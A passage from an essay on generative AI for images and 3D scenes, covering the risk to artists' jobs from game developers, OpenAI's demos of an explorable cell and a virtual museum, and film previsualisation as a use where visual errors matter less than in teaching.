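Artists' jobs seem more at risk than most, because developers disclose using AI mainly for pictures, which a small developer would otherwise have paid an artist to make. Some of these pictures don't replace paid work, because a developer who expects to earn $300 wasn't going to hire anyone. Karpathy wasn't going to hire an artist to make his Hobbiton either. The danger to jobs comes from studios that have a budget and decide to spend less of it on people.

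### Outside games

There is much less evidence outside games. OpenAI shows demos of a 3D cell that people can cut open and inspect, and of a virtual science museum with five exhibits, but no school or museum appears to be using them.

Film may be the easiest fit. Directors often plan a scene with a rough animation, called a previsualisation, to decide where the camera goes before they pay for a crew. Karpathy's scene can only be watched, but a previsualisation doesn't need to do more than that. The film's audience never sees it, so a mistake such as a floating window does no harm. A similar mistake would matter more in a biology lesson, because a pupil who sees part of a cell floating outside the membrane may believe it belongs there.
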